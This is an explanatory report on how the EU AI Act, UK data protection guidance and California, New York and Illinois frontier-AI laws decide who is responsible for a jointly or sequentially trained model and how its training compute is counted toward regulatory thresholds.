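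Technology companies objected to parts of the ICO's position. Developers accepted that they were controllers while developing a model, but most industry responses argued that developers had too little influence over its later use to be controllers at that stage. One company argued that joint controllership created confusion and preferred contracts with defined roles and liabilities. A trade body warned that a dominant partner might unfairly push its obligations onto the other. This could easily happen in a joint run between a large AI company and a university.

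The ICO replied that joint controllers don't have to share every responsibility equally. They can agree on who does what, but their agreement can't override the facts about who has control. The consultation drew only 16 responses. Five of the seven respondents who used the survey form agreed with the ICO's analysis, which is weak evidence of wider support.

A test of influence is harder to apply than a test of possession. A regulator would need contracts, messages and records of decisions to find out who directed a run, and the partners might disagree about what they meant. Data protection law also assigns duties rather than quantities. Joint controllers can agree that one will answer requests from the public while the other looks after security, but this doesn't determine how much compute to attribute to each partner.

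## How does the EU AI Act assign a jointly trained model?

The EU AI Act's thresholds apply to a model's total compute, so nobody has to divide the compute of a joint training run among the partners. The main difficulty is identifying the model's provider, who is responsible for all of it.

### Who counts as the provider

Article 3(3), which the European Commission explains in its guidelines of July 2025, defines a provider as a person, public authority, agency "or other body" that develops a general-purpose model or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The provider can be outside the EU and can give the model away. The definition doesn't include paying for the training or owning the chips, so GENCI would not have become the provider of BLOOM just by granting computer time.

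Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission's examples include downloads, cloud services and copies installed on a customer's machines. They also include internal use that is essential for providing a service to others, so a partner could place a joint model on the market without releasing it.

If partners A and B both have the weights, and A releases the model a week before B releases it under another name, a literal reading of "for the first time" means that only A placed it on the market. Partners could then decide which of them is the provider by choosing who releases first. None of the Commission's examples covers this situation.

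### Coordinators and consortia

Paragraph 51 of the guidelines comes closest to a rule for joint runs. It begins with simpler cases:

- If actor A develops a model and markets it, A is the provider.
- If B develops a model on A's behalf and A markets it, A is still the provider.
- If A uploads its model to a website that C runs, A is the provider and C is not.

In the last example, different people or organisations develop a model for a "collaborative or consortium", which then puts it on the market. The provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, and the European Commission wants this decided case by case.

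This wording describes a group that has others develop a model for it, but in many partnerships the members do the training themselves. The Commission probably means to include these partnerships, since its *General FAQ* says the examples deal with "collaborative development", but it doesn't explain how to identify a coordinator. It could be the partner that runs the meetings, signs the contracts, directs the training or decides on release. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says the answer depends on the facts and the contracts, but the part about contracts is the website's own interpretation, because paragraph 51 doesn't mention them.

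Footnote 12 mentions control of the weights in a different context, where someone modifies an existing model and it may be unclear whether the original provider or another company made the change. The Commission suggests that who controls the weights may be an important factor, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, an online connection to the provider's servers. The customer then chooses the training material, but the provider keeps the weights. This partly supports the control rule, but the footnote doesn't extend it to consortia.

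### How firm is this guidance?

The guidelines, C(2025) 5045, are not binding. They show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

The guidelines also appear to be the current version. Mayer Brown gives them two later dates, 28 April and 18 July 2026, but the law firm most likely got the year wrong. The text it describes has the same 10²³ threshold and covers the same kinds of output as the 2025 version, and the second date is exactly one year after the original date. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the page that offers the text in 24 languages, still showed only the original date in May 2026, which rules out a published revision in April but not one in July.

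The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had earlier proposed a lower threshold of 10²² FLOP for general-purpose models in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). INTELLECT-1, the decentralised model trained with about 6 × 10²² FLOP, would have exceeded that threshold but is below the final one of 10²³. The Commission explains that the models below 10²³ that it had relied on were non-commercial groups' research projects, which it decided did not represent the models the Act should cover. Many publicly funded joint runs are projects of this kind.

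The draft already contained the three simpler examples from paragraph 51, in nearly the same words. But if a developer did enough further training on its own model, the draft counted the result as a distinct model. Under the final text, anything the provider does after the start of the main pre-training run, or has someone do on its behalf, belongs to the same model. A partner that fine-tunes a joint model for the coordinator is therefore still working on the original model. An outside company that modifies the model for itself falls under separate rules, and normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

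### What each partner adds to the total

The cumulative count comes from recital 111 of the Act, which covers computation used to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. The annex to the guidelines applies this count to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. For the 10²³ threshold, the European Commission counts only operations that directly update the model's weights. A partner that only generates private training text therefore adds to the count for 10²⁵ but not to the count for 10²³.

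The cumulative count includes the compute a partner uses to generate private synthetic data, even data it discards. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If the partners merge existing weights into the new model or start from them, the compute used to produce those weights also counts.

Besides public synthetic data, safety tests and failed experiments, the Commission excludes from the total the compute used to train a "teacher" model, which Casper and colleagues would include. The compute used to run the teacher counts if it generates private training data. The Commission also excludes the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the recomputation of activations, which is the most likely reason for the gap between BLOOM's two estimates.

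Here is an invented run with three partners, in which A coordinates and will market the model:

| Contribution | Partner | Compute (FLOP) | Counts toward 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | A | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Private synthetic data, of which A uses a tenth | B | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes, all of it |
| Earlier model whose weights go into the new one | C | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Training of a teacher model | C | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
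| Safety tests | B | 1.0 × 10²³ | No |

The model's cumulative training compute is:

(7.5 + 1.5 + 2.0) × 10²⁴ = 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

It therefore exceeds the threshold for systemic risk, although A's own machines performed only 7.5 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Adding up every row would give 1.7 × 10²⁵, which is also wrong.

Small changes in what B does would alter the result. If B published its synthetic data, the total would fall to 9.5 × 10²⁴ and the presumption of systemic risk would no longer apply, although the model would be just as capable. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data, but the partners in a joint run know where the data came from. If B mistakenly reported only the tenth of its data that A used, the total would be about 9.7 × 10²⁴, and A couldn't discover the mistake from the data it received.

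### When the coordinator must notify the Commission

The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Because developers reserve their chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking the total during training and for the rest of the model's life. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, notes that the draft did not cover notification in detail, whereas the final text makes clear that notification may be due before training ends.

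A notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method, including any approximations. In the example, A would report 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP through EU SEND, the online platform that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* requires providers to use. But A can supply only the first row of the table from its own records. Before training starts, it needs to find out:

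- how much synthetic data B will generate, including what it expects to discard, with what model, and whether B intends to publish it;
- how much compute C used to train the weights it is contributing;
- the number and type of chips, the hours and the expected utilisation, if another partner lends a cluster;
- who will fine-tune the model later, and roughly how much compute that will take.

The partners also have to tell A when their plans change. If they add training data partway through, as happened in BLOOM's run, a model just below the threshold could cross it.

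A provider may need such records even for a model trained with well below 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider's technical documentation must cover the computational resources and energy used. Providers of some openly released models are exempt.

The early deadline is a problem for partners that haven't decided who will release the model. The definition of a provider depends on placing the model on the market, but the notification may be due months before that happens. Orrick complains that the guidelines don't properly explain which duties apply during development, although an earlier question-and-answer document had promised that the AI Office would clarify this.

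It is also unclear whose knowledge starts the two-week notification period. If B realises in March that its data will take the total past 10²⁵, but tells A only in June, A could argue that the period starts in June. The guidelines refer to what the provider can reasonably foresee. If the consortium is the provider, B's knowledge might count as the consortium's, and the notification would then have been due in March.

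### BLOOM, Apertus and Grok 4.5

BLOOM came out in 2022, before these duties existed. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission doesn't expect them to retrain a model when that isn't possible. BLOOM's compute falls between the Act's two thresholds, so the model would count as a general-purpose model without systemic risk.

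Under paragraph 51, Hugging Face is the most likely provider because of its coordinating role in BigScience. Hosting the files wouldn't be enough to make it the provider. The alternative is BigScience itself, since "other body" may be broad enough to include a research workshop without legal personality, but the Commission would still need someone to respond to its requests or pay a fine.

It is also not certain whether a research workshop that gives away a model supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. If it does, the open-source exemption might remove most of the provider's documentation duties, but the provider would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training material. The exemption would depend on the exact terms of BLOOM's licence, because the European Commission accepts proportionate and objective safety restrictions on use, but not a general ban on commercial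 use.

The extra time doesn't apply to Apertus, because it came out in September 2025. Training its larger version took an estimated 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and even an error of 30% would raise that only to 8.2 × 10²⁴. But if the developers built Apertus 1.5 on the original weights, the additional training belongs to the same model, and they should add its compute to the total.

The provider could be the Swiss AI Initiative or whichever of the three institutions coordinated the work. Because Switzerland is outside the EU, the provider needs an authorised representative in the EU unless the model qualifies for the open-source exemption.

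The company named SpacexAI LLC as the provider in its EU summary for Grok 4.5. The Act's definition supports this, because Cursor sells access to the model under SpaceXAI's brand and as part of its own coding tool. The Commission distinguishes a model's provider from a company that builds the model into a product, which has separate duties for that product. But Cursor also helped train the model, and the guidelines have no category for a company that is both a co-developer and a reseller.

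The model very probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, so SpaceXAI would have had to notify the Commission. If the output of Cursor's agents became private training data, SpaceXAI could not have given an accurate figure without knowing how much compute those agents used. Cursor was still a separate company at the time, so SpaceXAI could have obtained that number only if their contract required Cursor to share it or Cursor chose to.

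### What happens if a partner won't cooperate?

The guidelines do not require partners to give the coordinator their figures. EU law does impose a similar duty when another company takes over as provider of a high-risk AI system, for example by substantially modifying it. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments of July 2026 clarify that the original provider must then cooperate closely, share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. A coordinator of a joint run could benefit from similar rights, but would have to negotiate them with its partners before the run starts.

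The guidelines also don't provide for joint liability. If the coordinator is the provider, the other partners apparently have no duties under these rules, even if one of them supplied most of the compute. If the consortium is the provider, the guidelines don't specify whether the Commission can demand full payment of a fine from any one member.

Which partner counts as the provider affects the maximum fine, which is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion, but if a university with a budget of €200 million coordinated the same run, the maximum would be €15 million. Large companies therefore have a reason to let a small partner coordinate. The Commission could reject such an arrangement after looking at who really made the decisions, as the British data protection regulator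 would, but it hasn't committed to that test.

More recent guidance, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), covers how a single organisation divides responsibility for systemic risk. It interprets part of the voluntary code that providers can follow to show compliance. Under the code, providers must assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing. Partners could divide their work under the same four headings, but the Commission couldn't tell from this which of them was the provider.

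### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began to apply. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the AI Office's new powers, which include requesting documents, evaluating models and demanding corrections.

The AI Office used the first of these powers within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions concerned the safety and security of models, including independent evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training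 material nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

Under the Act, these requests go to providers, and the Commission can fine them for incorrect or misleading answers. A coordinator that passed on a partner's wrong figure could therefore be fined, while the partner might never receive a request. A coordinator would be wise to ask its partners for the underlying records as well as the totals.

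*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. None of the requests reported so far concerns the provider of a jointly trained model, so paragraph 51 has not yet been tested publicly.

Uuk also describes an open letter in which several campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament point out that the Act's most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check those claims, including how much compute a provider used. For a joint run, the Commission would have to compare the coordinator's figure with records from every partner that supplied chips, data or earlier weights.

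## How do American laws assign a jointly trained model?

American state laws place their duties on whoever trained a model, whereas the EU AI Act places them on the party that markets it. A company that only pays for a training run or resells the model therefore generally falls outside the state laws. When several partners trained a model together, any of them could be responsible, and the state laws are much less clear about which partner has to comply.

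Three states have passed such laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 will take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

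According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any developer whose models people in these states can use, wherever the developer is based. The law firm says that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### How the three laws define a developer

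Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) observes that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions in the California and New York laws. But small differences in wording matter for joint runs. The table draws on three texts: AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law; the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that replaced the original text of the RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the official text of SB 315.

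| Term | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | No definition | Includes a "joint venture" and a "group of persons acting in concert" | Same as New York |
| Frontier developer | A person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute | Same as California | A person who "trains, or initiates the training of" such a model with compute above the threshold |
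| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" | Same | Same |
| Affiliate | A person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another | Same | Same |

A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. The compute figure covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer. The model that A, B and C trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore a frontier model in all three states, regardless of who supplied the chips. It is harder to decide who its frontier developer is.

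### Whose compute does SB 53 count?

California defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on that model to exceed the threshold. In a joint run, the compute "the person has used" could mean the compute for the whole run or only that partner's share.

If the law counts only each partner's part of the compute, in effect a pro rata count, A, B and C each fall short of 10²⁶ operations. The result is still a frontier model, but none of them is a frontier developer, so nobody would have to publish a transparency report about it or tell the state about a serious incident.

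If it means the whole run, each of the three partners that took part in the training has used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and is a frontier developer.

The wording gives some support to the narrower reading. The clause seems meant partly to protect people who make small changes to a finished model. Someone who briefly fine-tunes a frontier model has in a sense trained it, but hasn't used 10²⁶ operations to do so. To exclude that person, the law has to count only the compute they used themselves. A partner in a joint run could argue that the other partners' compute should be left out for the same reason.

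But a partner in the original run helped carry out the training, and "used" doesn't obviously mean "supplied". When engineers from Microsoft and NVIDIA trained Megatron-Turing NLG on NVIDIA's supercomputer, both firms used the machine, and no part of the computation belonged to Microsoft alone. Reading "used" as "supplied" is more plausible when each partner runs its own cluster, since each can point to the operations its own chips performed.

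Other parts of California law favour counting the whole run. SB 53 is in the state's Business and Professions Code, where the singular includes the plural unless the context requires otherwise. This rule has the same wording in Justia's *2009 California Business and Professions Code* (2009) and Counsel Stack's *California Business and Professions Code § 16*, a 2026 copy. A court could therefore read "the person has used" as "the persons have used" and add the partners' compute together. The legislature also told courts to interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes.

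SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies but has no matching rule for their compute. Under the narrow reading, a company could therefore divide a run between two subsidiaries, each using 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and neither would be a frontier developer. The legislature is unlikely to have meant to allow this.

Lawyers' summaries tend to leave the clause out. The Future of Privacy Forum, for example, describes frontier developers simply as entities that "trained or initiated the training" of these models. Summaries omit details, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that readers of the law haven't generally thought that a partner's share matters.

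A court would probably count the whole run, though partners with separate clusters would have a serious argument against it. California could also settle the question without a court, because its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier developer. The department has to consider whether people can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated the answer is, and whether outsiders can check it. Counting each partner's share does badly on all three criteria, since shares can change during a run and the partners may be the only ones who know them.

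### Joint ventures and groups acting in concert

Alternatively, the partnership itself could be the "person" who trained the model. SB 53 doesn't define "person". The word must cover companies, since the law has special rules for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but it is unclear whether it also covers an informal group of companies. The opening provisions of the Business and Professions Code, in Justia's copy, don't define the word either. A different chapter of the code includes "associations and other organizations of persons" in its definition, according to Casemine's *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 17201*, but that definition applies only to that chapter.

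California's legislature had passed a clearer definition of a developer in 2024, in SB 1047. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) quotes it in a footnote. The developer was the "person" that performed a model's initial training, and a "person" could be a joint venture or a group of persons acting in concert. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to develop, as well as some fine-tuned models. Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) dates the governor's veto to 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53.

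The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 gives little support to a partner who argues that the legislature left the definition out to exclude informal groups. The analysis calls SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047, but attributes this to a lighter approach based on transparency. That approach is a reason to have fewer duties, but it doesn't explain why partners should escape them.

New York and Illinois use almost the same definition as SB 1047. In those states, A, B and C can together be one person that has used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so nobody has to divide the compute. This is close to the single-developer rule that Casper and colleagues propose, but broader because it doesn't require a formal partnership. The definition could cover a research workshop such as BigScience, since it also lists associations and committees. It is less clear whether strangers who lend chips to a decentralised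 run are "acting in concert".

The definition of "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group", so a public supercomputing centre or a state university could argue that it isn't a person under these laws. If that argument succeeded, only its private partners in a joint training run could be developers.

Illinois also leaves out the clause about what "the person has used" and applies the compute figure to the training, so a partner that supplied 20% of a run would find it much harder to argue that its share was too small. New York kept the Californian clause, but its broader definition of a person makes the clause less of a problem.

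Neither New York's law nor Illinois's specifies how the members of a group divide its duties, or whether each member also counts individually as a frontier developer. The laws don't make partners jointly liable for each other's penalties either. New York's law expressly allows a large developer to argue that someone else is responsible for a harm, so partners could blame one another.

### How the revenue test treats partners

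All three laws place extra duties on a "large frontier developer", one whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and report regularly on the risks of using their models internally.

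The main civil penalties apply only to large developers. In California they can reach $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Suppose a laboratory with $50 million in revenue and a company with $20 billion in revenue jointly train a model using 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each uses its own cluster for half of the run, and neither controls the other.

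| Interpretation | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Each partner used only its own half | Neither | Neither |
| Each partner used the whole run | Both | The company |
| The partners are one group | The group | The group, if its members' revenue counts |

When each partner counts the whole run, the laboratory has only the lighter duties. The company's revenue doesn't count toward the laboratory's, because working together on a model doesn't make two firms affiliates. A minority stake wouldn't make them affiliates either unless it came with control, a term that none of the three laws defines.

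The result changes if the company supplies only money and chips and leaves the training to the laboratory. The laboratory is then the only frontier developer, and not a large one. Since investment isn't revenue, the laboratory could spend hundreds of millions of dollars of the company's money on the training run without facing the main penalties.

Treating the partners as a group raises a different problem, because an informal group has no revenue of its own. If its revenue is the sum of its members' revenue, three firms with $300 million each would together count as a large developer, although none would alone. If members' revenue doesn't count, a group that includes one of the world's biggest companies could avoid the extra duties.

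A new joint company could avoid them too, at least for a while, because it had no revenue in the previous year. If one partner controls it, that partner's revenue counts. But if three partners own a third each, perhaps none of them controls it alone, and the statutes' definition of an affiliate doesn't mention joint control. EU merger law, by contrast, has a specific rule for jointly controlled businesses.

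New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers with more than $100 million in compute spending, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Because this threshold applied to each developer, it would have covered a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, but it would also have required a rule for dividing the cost of a joint run. If each partner counted only what it paid, three partners that paid $60 million each would all have been below the limit, even though the run cost $180 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced this test with one based on revenue.

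### Grok 4.5 before and after the purchase of Cursor

SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force when SpaceXAI and Cursor released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. It is uncertain whether the training run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. If it did, SpaceXAI would be a frontier developer under almost any interpretation of the law, because it helped train the model and its corporate group owned all the chips. It would also be a large frontier developer, because its parent, SpaceX, had far more than $500 million in revenue.

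If a court reads the law as counting the whole training run for each partner, Cursor was also a frontier developer. Before SpaceX's purchase closed on 14 August, Cursor would have been a large frontier developer only if its own 2025 revenue exceeded $500 million. SpaceX's revenue would have counted toward that threshold before the purchase only if SpaceX's right to buy Cursor already gave it control, which seems doubtful.

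Cursor became an affiliate of SpaceX when the purchase closed. SpaceX's revenue would then make Cursor a large frontier developer regardless of its own revenue, and Cursor would need a published safety framework. SB 53 doesn't specify whether to count 2025 revenue from a company that became an affiliate only in 2026, but its wording seems to include it. It is also unclear whether a framework from SpaceX would be enough.

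In California, the purchase did not combine the two companies' compute, because affiliates matter only for the revenue test. If each partner counted only its own part of a later joint model such as Grok 4.7, California would still have to separate the two companies' compute, even though they have the same owner. In New York or Illinois, the two companies could have been a group acting in concert both before and after the purchase.

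### Sharing and releasing a joint model

Partners often need to exchange unfinished weights. In all three states, this doesn't count as deploying the model if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, and Illinois also exempts exchanges made mainly for research. A can therefore send the weights to B during training without publishing a transparency report. Giving B the model later to use in B's own products does count as deployment.

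A partner that trains a model but never deploys it doesn't have to publish a transparency report. If it is a large developer, it still needs a safety framework, which must cover how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. For a joint run, the framework should also cover the copies its partners hold.

Two partners may also have to report the same incident. California gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident that involves one of its models. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Suppose C discovers an incident but doesn't tell A for a week. If they are separate developers, A's reporting period starts when it learns of the incident. If they are one group, C's knowledge could start the period for both, and the 72-hour deadline could pass before A hears about the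 incident.

From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, which should prevent partners from auditing one another if they share a stake in the model. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, but the law doesn't specify whether this includes a partner's records. A developer that relies on a partner's cluster or data would need to secure that access in its contract with the partner.

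### Universities and transferred models

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that share computing resources. The RAISE Act had a similar exemption for universities before it was amended.

The exemption covers a university but not its partners. Suppose a company supplies 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a New York university supplies 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model together. Training takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, so the model is still a frontier model. The company is a frontier developer if it counts the whole run, but neither party is one if the company counts only its own part.

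Universities outside New York don't benefit from this exemption, and neither California nor Illinois has one like it. The revenue test in those two states includes income from outside AI. A private university that trained a frontier model with a company could therefore be a large frontier developer if its tuition fees, grants and other income together exceeded $500 million.

The amendment removed a clause under which a developer that transferred all the intellectual property in a frontier model also transferred its legal status to the buyer. Under the new text, the seller remains a frontier developer because it "has trained" the model, and a buyer that did none of the training doesn't become one. If B and C sell their rights to A after a joint run, they may keep their status as developers even though they can no longer test or withhold the model.

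New York and Illinois now rely on a filed disclosure statement instead. A large developer must have a current one to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state, and must renew it whenever the model's ownership changes. It isn't clear whether the buyer must also file, because the duty applies to large frontier developers but the penalty of $1,000 a day applies to "any person" who operates such a model without a current statement.

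These filings could help regulators find the partners behind a joint company. If the company is privately held, it must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it. A partner connected to the run only by a contract wouldn't appear on the list.

### Federal reporting

The states took their compute figure from federal policy. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that 10²⁶ matches the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 of 2023. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement that reporting. It would have required American companies, and others in the country, to report to the department if they were conducting or planning a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquired a sufficiently powerful computing cluster.

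The proposal applied the threshold to the whole training run, so a partner couldn't easily have avoided reporting by pointing to its small share of the compute. But in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule, President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

A more recent executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. Crowell & Moring report that the order doesn't set a compute threshold for covered models and leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency. A binding federal law that defined "developer" could also affect joint runs in California. SB 53 doesn't apply where it conflicts with federal law, and the Department of Technology must recommend definitions that match federal ones as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

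SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. This could matter when a company trains a model with a national laboratory.

### The state laws compared

| Law | Unit counted | Who is responsible in a joint run | What is left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | The model's compute and cost | Whoever performed the initial training, including a joint venture or group | Whether each member of a group was also a developer |
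| SB 53 (California) | The model's compute, then the compute "the person has used" | Probably every partner that took part in the training | Whether a partner counts the whole run or its share, and whether a group is a person |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Same as SB 53 | The joint venture or group, and possibly each partner, except for exempt universities | Whose revenue counts for a group, and which member carries out its duties |
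| SB 315 (Illinois) | The model's compute | The joint venture or group, and probably each partner that took part in the training | Whose revenue counts for a group, and whether partners must open their records to an auditor |

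## Who counts the compute when partners train one after another?

Developers can also train a model one after another. One trains a general model, called a base model, and another continues training from its weights, often to improve it at a particular kind of work. The second developer performs only some of the operations behind the final model but benefits from all of them. A legal rule therefore has to specify whether the base model's compute counts toward the second developer's total. The answer may depend on whether the two developers planned the handover together.

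Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act doesn't address who must comply when someone modifies or fine-tunes a general-purpose model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines fill this gap by comparing the second developer's compute with the first's.

### The EU's one-third rule

A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator, the European Commission uses a third of the original model's training compute. The test has four steps:

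1. Check whether the modifier is working for itself or on behalf of the original provider. The rule applies only if it is working for itself.
2. Find the compute used to train the original model, C₀. For a model with systemic risk, this is the cumulative training compute. For other models, it covers only the operations that directly update the weights.
3. Estimate the compute used for the modification, M.
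4. If M > C₀/3, treat the modifier as the provider of the modified model.

The short formula gives BLOOM about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so an outside company would become the provider of a modified BLOOM after adding more than 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The fine-tuning that produced BLOOMZ took about a tenth of that threshold.

A modifier often doesn't know C₀. If it can't reasonably be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it either, it uses a fixed limit instead:

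| Original model | Fallback limit for the modification |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | 10²⁵ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Any other model | 10²³ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

These limits are usually stricter than the real one, because most original models took more compute to train than the threshold used in the fallback. If the original model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and has no systemic risk, the real limit is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, sixty times the fallback. A modifier therefore has good reason to look for the original's parameter and token counts, and is left with the stricter fallback if the original developer keeps them secret.

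According to the European Commission's FAQ, a modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and new training data. Its copyright policy and public training summary also cover only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and assess the risks, because the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen the effects of such a large change. A modifier that wrongly decides it isn't a provider could face restricted access to its model as well as a fine, both of which the Commission can now impose, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

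### Why the limit depends on the original model

The European Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Fine-tuning a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Fine-tuning one with 100 billion parameters on the same data takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Only the second would exceed a fixed limit of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

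The short formula shows what the relative test measures. If the original developer trained P parameters on D₀ tokens and the modifier trains the same parameters on D₁ tokens, then:

M / C₀ = (6 × P × D₁) / (6 × P × D₀) = D₁ / D₀

If the model stays the same size, a modifier becomes a provider when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, because the number of parameters cancels out of the compute ratio. For BLOOM, that threshold is about 122 billion tokens. A modifier that adds parameters needs fewer new tokens to reach the limit.

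The disadvantage is that the limit rises with the compute used to train the original model. Someone could add 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ and stay below a third, even though the modification alone used nine times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could still find such a modification significant. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now exceed a third and expects the rule to matter more later.

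### Working on the original provider's behalf

Suppose A trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and B then trains it further with another 2 × 10²⁴. If A hired B to do this, B's compute counts toward the same model. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so A must notify the Commission that its model has passed the threshold for systemic risk.

If B trains the model for itself, A's model stays at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. B has added less than a third of that, so it doesn't become a provider. The modified model has used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the European Commission includes the compute used to produce any existing weights a developer starts from, but the one-third rule doesn't make anyone the provider of that version. The same chips could have performed the same operations in both cases, so the legal result depends entirely on who B was working for.

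The Commission doesn't define "on behalf of". Payment from A and an obligation to return the improved weights would be strong evidence that B trained the model on A's behalf. If B keeps the model and sells it under its own name, B is probably working for itself, even if A gave it technical help.

### Does the modifier inherit compute under SB 53?

California's SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. It doesn't require the preceding model to be the developer's own. On the most natural reading, a modified model's total therefore includes the compute used to train its base. If developer A trains a base with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and developer B adds 4 × 10²⁵, the resulting model has a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ and is a frontier model.

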